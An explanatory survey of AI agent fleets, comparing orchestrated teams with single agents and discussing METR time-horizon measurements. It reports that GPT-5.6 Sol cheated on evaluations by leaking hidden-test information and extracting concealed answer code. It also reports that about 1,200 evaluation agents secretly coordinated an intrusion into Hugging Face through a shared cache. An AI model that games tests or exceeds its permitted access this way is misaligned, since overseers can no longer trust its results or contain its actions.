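# Agent fleets and open-ended research: what autonomous AI agents can do and where people still direct them

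## What agent fleets are and what makes research open-ended

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools, and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. An agent fleet is a group of agents that work at the same time on one goal or a shared set of goals. Some fleets have only three or four agents and answer a single search query. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of about ten thousand agents that does machine-learning research, and a fleet of about the same size produced a claimed mathematical proof.

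People have used agent fleets for software, mathematics, laboratory science and AI research, with very uneven results. Much of the unevenness seems to depend on whether it takes an expert's judgement to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### How one agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command or a web search. If it produces a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model.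 This repeats until the model produces a final message, which ends the turn. The final message often matters less than what the tool calls changed, which for a coding agent means the files.

In this design, each request to the model is self-contained, so whatever the agent has learned about the job must be in the prompt or in a file it can reopen. The prompt must also fit within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for input and output together. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window fills up after 200 steps, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

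The usual remedy is compaction. Once the token count passes a threshold, the scaffold replaces the long record with a much shorter version, and the agent continues from that. In early versions of Codex, the user triggered compaction manually and the model wrote an ordinary summary. By January 2026, Codex compacted automatically, and the shorter version included an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation.

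Compaction lets an agent work for days, but the summary that replaces its earlier context can leave out things that matter. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer research questions from unpublished papers. The agents acknowledged the rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach, but later ignored them. The researchers call this instruction drift and attribute it to compaction. That is a plausible reading of the logs, but session resets may also have contributed. A software bug forced the scaffold to reset the sessions 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and each time the agent lost some of its accumulated context.

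### From one agent to a fleet

A fleet adds a few steps around this loop. A person or an agent divides the goal into parts. The scaffold starts an agent on each part, with its own prompt and context window. The agents work in parallel and exchange messages or files. Then a person or an agent has to combine the pieces and check the whole.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that researches questions on the web. A lead agent reads the user's query, plans the research, and saves the plan to memory so that it isn't lost when the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents with separate search tasks. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, searches again, and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more subagents. When it has enough information, another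 agent matches claims in the report to the documents that support them.

Splitting work among subagents saves time and space in the lead agent's context window. A subagent can read a great deal in its own context window and return a page, so the lead agent never has to hold the raw material. One of Anthropic's examples is a request for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, which splits easily because each company can be researched independently. Work splits badly when its pieces depend on each other, and in June 2025 Anthropic thought most coding fell into that category. Large software projects built by fleets have since tested that judgement. Compared with a chat, a single agent in Anthropic's data from that time used about four times as many tokens, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many.

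### Four layouts

The simplest layout is a set of independent agents. They attempt the same task without any contact, and someone keeps the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts really are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 1% and 300 agents, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. This formula explains much of the appeal of large fleets, but it depends on two conditions that often fail. The first is that the attempts are independent. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, and Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas generated by language models were not duplicates. If 300 attempts amounted to 15 distinct ones, the 95% would drop to 14%. The second condition is that somebody can find the one success among 299 failures. If a program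 can do that, the failures waste only compute, but if an expert has to read all 300 attempts, the fleet mostly creates work for the expert.

In the orchestrator layout, which Anthropic's system uses, one agent divides the work, assigns the parts to subagents and combines the results. How well this avoids duplicated work depends on how good the assignments are. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Asaria and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that an orchestrator assigning research must know in advance which questions will prove productive, which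 nobody in research knows. However, they are proposing a rival form of organisation and have not yet compared the two on equal compute.

Peers on a shared workspace start without an orchestrator. They read from and write to a common message board, file store or code repository, and each decides what to work on. They may duplicate each other's work. They may also herd, because groups that share every result at once tend to converge early, sometimes on the wrong answer. A hierarchy can also emerge among peers. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared package cache into a message board and used it to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asaria and colleagues recount that within days the agents had coordinators, separate workstreams, mailboxes, veto conventions and cryptographic signatures, none of which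 their operators had planned.

An evolving population is organised around candidate solutions, and the agents only produce new ones. The system keeps an archive of candidates, has a language model propose changes to some of them, scores the new versions automatically, and keeps those that do well as parents for the next round. AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for algorithms this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2026) applies the method to coding agents, which rewrite their own code and stay in the archive according to their scores on programming benchmarks. Because selection happens in every round, this layout cannot run without an automatic way to score candidates.

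Real fleets mix these layouts. In the ten-thousand-agent population, a few hundred "principal investigators" write competing proposals for a limited pool of compute, and a panel of AI judges scores them. Each winner then directs a group of roughly a hundred agents through a fixed sequence of stages. Asaria and colleagues count every agent that has ever done research in the system, so fewer than ten thousand may be working at any one time. Outside reviewers have not yet examined the papers the system produced.

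### How long a task is, and whether a verifier exists

A common measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It is useful, but people tend to read it as a measure of general research ability. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that fine-tuning a small language model differs from coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

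The objection confuses a task's length with whether it has a verifier. A verifier is a procedure for deciding whether a result is right, or better than the last one, such as a test suite, a score or a proof checker. A task is verifiable if a verifier can determine success without expert judgement. A task is open-ended if the researcher must also decide what to test, what evidence would suffice and when to change course.

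The length of a task does not determine whether its result can be verified. Fixing a small bug so that a failing test passes is short and verifiable. Moving a large codebase to another programming language may take a team months, yet the result is verifiable wherever the old tests still apply. Deciding which of two half-formed ideas deserves the next experiment can take ten minutes, and no program can check the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which it defined as handling well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is about how long well-defined tasks can be, and it does not cover questions that somebody still has to define.

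Two machine learning tasks illustrate the difference. The first is to lower a model's training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text it learns from. An agent changes the training code, runs it, checks the loss, keeps the change if the loss fell, and tries again. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, a program released in March 2026, is essentially this loop applied to a small model. The agent never has to understand why a change worked or decide what would count as evidence. A thousand agents could do the same, and a script could sort their results. People still do some of the thinking beforehand, when they fix the model's size, the data and the compute budget. Without those limits, an agent could lower the loss by training a bigger model for longer, and researchers would learn nothing from the result.

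One example is the question of how a language model's personas are structured and whether people can control them. A persona here is a stable pattern of behaviour, such as a formal or cautious manner. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent a version of this question, asking whether personas can be "decomposed, measured, and controlled as positions in a structured 'trait space'" by changing the model's weights, its internal numerical parameters. The brief specified that the agent should deliver a method for shifting behaviour, evidence on whether the shifts are independent and can be combined, and at least one test on a behaviour that the agent had not trained for.

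Even so, almost everything remains to be decided, including which traits the agent should study and why, and how to measure a trait like cheerfulness. Counting cheerful words is easy to automate, but a model fine-tuned on cheerful text will use them whether or not anything else about it has changed. One of the human graders called this sort of measure potentially circular. If a shift fails to carry over to untrained behaviour, the idea may be wrong or the training data may have been too limited, and the researcher has to judge which before deciding whether to go on. One could write an automatic score for any single step, but choosing the score would be a large part of the research.

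A question is not verifiable just because it involves numbers. The labs in Asaria and colleagues' population worked on making language-model training more efficient, a topic full of numbers. They were growing large models out of smaller trained ones, and whether that saved compute depended on whether they counted the small model's training against the budget. A very difficult question can still be verifiable. A mathematical conjecture may go unproven for a century, but a program can check a proof of it if someone writes the proof in a formal language.

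### The phases of research and the places where people direct it

Research on AI contains both kinds of task, usually within the same project. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has drawn up a list of more than sixty tasks that make up such work at leading companies, modelled on O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The tasks fall into six categories, which OpenAI has used to sort the activity of its own agents and glosses as follows:

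1. Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources.
2. Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build: code and datasets.
4. Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
5. Analyze: experiments, models, deployment, and outside work.
6. Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Verifiers are most common in the Build and Run phases, where code either passes its tests or fails, and a training run either stays healthy or crashes. They are scarce in Decide and in the parts of Design and Analyze where someone has to judge whether an idea is interesting or what a result means. Epoch AI acknowledges that the list describes how people do this research now, and that AI systems might make progress in completely different ways.

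The same taxonomy includes a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated each task, and the upper levels differ mainly in what is left for the human. At level 3, the AI does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Only level 5 has little or no human involvement. Saying that an agent did a task can therefore describe quite different arrangements, so it helps to ask about five forms of human direction separately.

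- Choosing the question. The person who governs Asaria and colleagues' population assigns no tasks, but did set its first direction, to improve the training of language models, and writes each later call for proposals.
- Dividing the work. An orchestrator can take this over, within limits that people set. Anthropic's engineers wrote rules into the prompts about how many subagents a query deserves, after early versions had started fifty for a simple one.
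- Redirecting. Somebody notices during the run that an approach is failing, or that the agent has misread the task, and changes its course.
- Judging results. A person decides whether an answer is correct, whether it is new, and whether it is worth building on.
- Stopping. A person ends or pauses the work, or refuses to let it end. On PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small models, somebody had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

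OpenAI says its staff still set research goals, choose which findings to pursue further, and decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system.

Interventions are human inputs during a run that correct, redirect or unblock an agent. Counting them gives only a rough idea of how much people directed the work. Kirgis and colleagues report three. They patched a bug in the scaffold, which did not change the research. They extended the deadline by 24 hours after the agents had handed in their drafts, which overrode a decision to stop. Finally, they asked for a more readable rewrite, which required them to judge the result. People also do much to direct agents before a run begins, when they word the question, set the scaffold's rules and choose the score, and a count of interventions leaves this out.

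## Controlled comparisons of many agents with one

The formula for independent attempts gives the upper limit on a fleet's success rate. If a single agent solves 10% of a set of problems and a verifier can recognise a correct answer, the formula gives a success rate of $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, for twenty agents. But if every agent always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, twenty agents still solve only 10%.

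Real sets of problems usually fall in between. If agents have a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the other half, twenty of them solve 49%. More generally, let $p$ be the chance of success on a given problem and $\bar p$ its average over all the problems. If attempts on the same problem are independent, the expected share that $n$ agents solve is

$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n.$$

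The inequality holds because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$, so a fleet can reach at most 88%, and only if all the problems are equally hard. Copies of one model also rarely make independent attempts. Mixing models only partly fixes this, since Asaria and colleagues cite evidence that agents start out alike even across model families.

Without a verifier, somebody has to choose among the twenty answers. Choosing at random brings the success rate back to 10%. Voting selects the most common answer, which may well be a shared mistake when each agent is right only 10% of the time. Voting works better when agents are usually right. If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with an independent probability of 67%, the majority is right about 80% of the time.

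The odds are worse for sequential work. If a job has twenty steps and each succeeds with probability 95%, the whole job succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Sharing the steps among more agents doesn't improve this, and every handover is another step that can fail. But if a perfect check follows each step and the agent can retry a failed step once, the chance of success rises to 99.75% per step and 95% for the whole job.

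### Reasoning questions on an equal budget

A team of $K$ agents that exchange messages for $T$ rounds makes about $KT$ calls to the model. Studies often compare such a team with a single call, which doesn't separate the benefit of communication from the benefit of extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposes a rule for these comparisons in *PACE*. A team's win is evidence for communication only if the agents working without communication had at least as many resources, and a team's failure to win is evidence against communication only if those agents had no more resources than the team.

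The same preprint audits nine published studies. On average, the teams scored 3.2 percentage points below a single model call, and 4.2 points below baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. Some teams did beat a single call, but of the 123 such wins that could also be compared with a sampled baseline, 53 disappeared in that comparison. The direction of the results is fairly consistent, although nine studies are a small sample and results differed widely between tasks.

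One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), found that debate among agents beat a single run but did worse than a simple majority vote. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single run scored 67.0% on average, and five agents that answered and then debated scored 71.5%. A majority vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating scored 74.7%. The debate therefore used more computation and lowered the score by about three points.

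It can use a lot more. Suppose that each agent reads only its peers' messages from the previous round. By the accounting in *PACE*, the debate then uses as many tokens as

$$KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the share of one call's tokens that goes to the answer and not to the prompt. For five agents, two rounds and $r=\tfrac12$, that comes to twenty answers.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion when every agent has the same prompt, because no message can then contain evidence that the prompt lacked. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a version of this argument. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of $C$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information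 theory, then gives

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells you about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't create any. So an ideal reader of $C$ would do at least as well as an ideal reader of $M$.

Tran and Kiela tested how far the prediction holds for real models, which are not ideal readers. They used multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on several linked facts, and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. The teams included workers in sequence, workers on parallel subtasks, workers with roles such as solver and sceptic, a debate, and an ensemble with a judge.

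With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team, which used debate, averaged 38.8%. With a cap of 10,000, the difference almost disappeared. The single agent averaged 42.6%, and three of the teams averaged 42.0% or slightly more. Teams did better only with a cap of 100, which was too low for any of the systems to reason usefully. The single agent often used far fewer tokens than the cap allowed. With a cap of 1,000, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used fewer than 300 thinking tokens alone and around 500 in the sequential team.

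The researchers also found 124 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly alone but incorrectly in the sequential team. The team had usually strayed into considering other people and places, but in 23 of these cases the right answer appeared in its reasoning and not in its final answer. In another 72 cases only the team was right, often because the single agent had considered too few possibilities.

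The sequential team clearly beat the single agent when the researchers damaged the context by replacing 70% of its tokens with random ones. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics did not produce this reversal, so a context that is only cluttered may not justify using a team.

All this concerns text questions that fit in one context window. The inequality does not rule out gains when agents search the web or run programs, because they then bring in information that wasn't in $C$. *PACE* tests for such gains by splitting the evidence among debating agents. The result is hard to interpret, because the debate beat a pool of answers that used less compute but scored below chance on four-option questions. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that teams make most sense when their members differ, for example in permissions, models, sensors or independently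 checkable expertise.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with small teams on tasks that require tools. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5, on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four team layouts, for a total of 260 configurations.

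In the independent layout, three agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised layout, an orchestrator directed three subagents. In the decentralised layout, three peers debated. The hybrid layout combined an orchestrator with some conversation between peers. The independent layout had neither a vote nor a verifier, so its results don't test the formula for picking one success out of many attempts.

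The average success rates for three of the layouts were:

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across web pages) | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
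| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Finance Agent and PlanCraft are the extremes, and the logs contain a likely explanation. When a team assesses a merger in Finance Agent, one subagent can read the news, another can read the company's regulatory filings, and a third can consider the effect on operations, all without waiting for each other's findings. The single agent did these searches one after another and covered less material. In PlanCraft, a typical job is to look up a recipe, move six blocks onto a grid and craft a wall. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup took a moment and every agent could already see the inventory.

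The two benchmarks differ in whether later steps depend on earlier ones, not simply in difficulty. The researchers' measure of task complexity puts them almost level, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over all six benchmarks and all the team layouts, the average change from adding agents was −0.3%, but hardly any of the individual results were close to that average.

Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as equal, at around 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other details in the paper don't fit that claim well. According to an appendix, the single agent could use up to ten iterations and the three subagents up to 45 between them. In practice, the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the orchestrated team 27.7. By the rule in *PACE*, the losses on PlanCraft are convincing, because the teams lost despite their extra turns. The gains on Finance Agent are less convincing, because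 some may come from the additional work.

The paper also offers a rule of thumb, repeated by other researchers, that extra agents tend to hurt performance once one agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The threshold comes from a regression in which the effect of extra agents shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises ($p=0.004$). That effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the dependence between results on the same benchmark ($p=0.105$). The paper notes that the single agent's success rate itself remained significant, but that coefficient is positive and mostly reflects that some tasks are easier for single agents and teams alike, so it can't confirm the threshold.

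The rule did better in a separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it matched the outcome in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark, though each pairing had only 20 tasks. But debate between peer agents raised the WorkBench score from 62.9% to 66.4%, although the starting score was well above the supposed limit, and orchestration lowered scores on Terminal-Bench, where they were well below it. Whether a task can be divided seems to be a better guide to when more agents help than any fixed percentage.

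### A team that wins at nearly equal cost

Understanding a large codebase is an intermediate case, because several agents can explore different parts of it, but what one finds may change what another should look for. *AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 124 expert-written questions about 11 codebases. To answer one, an agent typically has to build the software, run it and trace what happens across many files. A language model graded each answer against a list of about 12 facts, and an answer counted only if it contained all of them.

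A single agent running Claude Opus 4.6 answered 32.3% of the questions. The researchers then added parts of a team one at a time. Four agents that divided a question and worked separately reached 39.5%. The score rose to 51.6% when the agents first explored on their own, negotiated the division and reviewed each other's findings. It reached 62.1% when agents could also receive messages while they worked, without stopping to wait for them. Division alone made the results slightly worse on questions about a system's overall architecture, which cut across any division of the code. With negotiation and messages added, those questions showed the largest gain of any category.

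The full team cost $19.45 per question, about six times as much as one agent. Ren and colleagues also ran a single agent six times, for a total of $17.76 per question, and kept the best run. This method scored 37.9%, so the team was 24 points better at nearly the same cost. With a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the margin was 19 points.

This is good evidence that coordination can help more than repetition, with some reservations. If each attempt had an independent 32.3% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 90% of the time. The reported figure is only 37.9%, so either the attempts failed on almost the same questions, or the researchers kept the best complete run rather than the best answer to each question. Their description fits both explanations, and the second would make the baseline quite weak. For free-form answers, *PACE* recommends a stronger baseline, in which one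 more model call reads all the separate answers and combines them. The researchers also built the system they were testing, and they ran each version only once per question.

Anthropic's research system showed a larger gain, but its cause is harder to identify. Ren and colleagues report that an orchestrator with parallel subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation, and that much of the gain came from extra tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The extra tokens may be worth the money when the answer is valuable, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of using more tokens.

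### How errors spread

Agents that exchange answers can correct each other, and they can also talk each other out of the truth. *PACE* includes a small model of this. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$ and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. The share of right agents then moves towards

$$p^*=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose that discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, so that $p^*$ is 75%. A group that starts at 60% improves to 66% after one round. A group that starts at 90% drops to 84%, even though discussion is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one. The model assumes that an agent's chance of changing its mind doesn't depend on how many peers disagree with it, which is surely too simple, but it explains why the same discussion could help weak agents and harm strong ones.

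*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs of agents that communicated over several rounds, on tasks that included medical questions, coding and finance. Many of the failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Groups agreed too early, ignored dissent or suppressed a minority that was right. The study covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often discussion corrects a wrong answer.

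Other errors arise before the agents communicate. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues annotated records from seven multi-agent frameworks. According to the summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from specification and system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from misalignment between agents, such as when one agent didn't pass on context or two agents worked from conflicting assumptions. The rest involved problems with checking the result or stopping too soon. Cemri and colleagues found that better prompts alone did not fix these problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the collection at more than 1,600 annotated records.

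An orchestrator that checks the work can stop some errors from spreading. Kim and colleagues report that agents omitted context they needed in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator, compared with 16% to 25% when working alone. In the hybrid layout, however, misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments appeared in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator alone.

The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and orchestrated agents by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not ratios of wrong answers. On the four benchmarks with full cost records, the failure rate rose from 53% for one agent to 63% for independent agents, a factor of about 1.2.

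### Larger teams and newer models

Adding agents also adds messages for every agent to read. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which doubling the size of a team roughly triples the total turns. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once a team exceeds three or four. But when they tested teams of up to nine agents with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from an orchestrated team of more than five.

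*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in app development, where tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure software quality, so a larger team could still produce better software.

There is little evidence on larger groups. Asaria and colleagues cite one equal-budget comparison with 16 agents, in which a network with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents did. That is far fewer agents than the thousands in fleets that have worked on mathematics and AI research.

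Most of these experiments used models from 2025, and newer models have changed some of the results. Kim and colleagues repeated the BrowseComp-Plus test with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. Single agents scored 45%, 36% and 34%, and the best teams scored 48%, 50% and 48%. Teams still helped, especially with the two models that scored lower alone. But the hybrid layout wasn't the best for any of the three models, although the regression had predicted it would be for all of them. With both Gemini models, independent agents did slightly better than a single agent, whereas they had done badly with the older models.

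A single agent with a better model can also do nearly as well as a team. On the codebase questions, one agent with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57.2%, compared with 32.3% for one Opus 4.6 agent and 62.1% for four. Ren and colleagues ran teams only with Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it remains unclear how much better four Opus 4.8 agents would do than one.

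## Long tasks and research problems scored by an automatic measure

A fleet can finish a job only if some agent can finish each part of it. The best-known measurements of what single agents can do come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a task an agent can complete, using tasks that a program can score. Other researchers give agents a score to improve and let them work for hours or days, sometimes with several agents working side by side. Agents have done well in both kinds of test, but people had always chosen the score beforehand.

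### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues measured task length by timing people with relevant expertise on a large set of software tasks, then ran AI agents on the same tasks. o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

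METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, describes the method in more detail. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR runs each agent six times on every task.

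The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

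$$h_{80}=h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If $\beta$ is 1, its 80% horizon is three hours, and it has a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task. If $\beta$ is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 45 minutes. The 80% horizon is probably more useful for a fleet, where one bad part can ruin the combined result.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Twenty copies of GPT-5 with a perfect verifier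 would therefore solve perhaps two-thirds of such tasks, or more if GPT-5 has a small chance of success on some of the tasks it failed in all six runs.

METR's long tasks also exclude much of the work that suits a fleet. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A long time horizon is therefore evidence about sequential work, which is where teams of agents did worst in the controlled comparisons. It doesn't show how large a project a fleet could complete by dividing the work.

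The human times are for people who are new to the job. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks a professional who already knew the project would usually be faster. A task rated at two hours may therefore take much less time for the person who would otherwise have done it.

### Why the longest readings are uncertain

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The table gives some of them and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

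| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published the first five rows before it corrected a calculation mistake in March 2026, so those values are slightly out of date, but the growth is far larger than any such correction. Based on the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

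The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is very wide. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and the newest models fail few tasks in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. If a model solves most of these long tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the task lengths the suite covers, and small changes in the results can move it by days. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

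The measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's January update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, mostly because the tasks had changed. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite is better, and it probably is, but neither model had improved in the meantime. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

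The time-horizon scale itself is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, and then rises almost linearly. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the long trend harder to interpret, because some of the rapid early doublings may have needed little improvement, and the more recent ones may represent more progress than they seem to.

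METR has responded by building harder tests. In November 2026 it published a large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

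### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code containing the expected answer.

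METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three ways of handling cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure may underestimate the agent, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model at this level. METR considers none of the numbers robust. At one doubling every 89 days, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than a year of progress.

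METR had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol partly from the general trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Fleets have the same problem. METR had people review suspicious runs before deciding how to score them. An orchestrator that accepts whatever passes the tests would also accept solutions that pass by cheating, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

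### How a search against a fixed score works

METR's tasks mostly end in success or failure, but much of machine-learning research has a score that can keep improving. Karpathy's Autoresearch relies on such a score. In one cycle, the agent might change the learning rate, train a small model for a fixed five minutes, and measure the loss on text held back from training. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the previous version.

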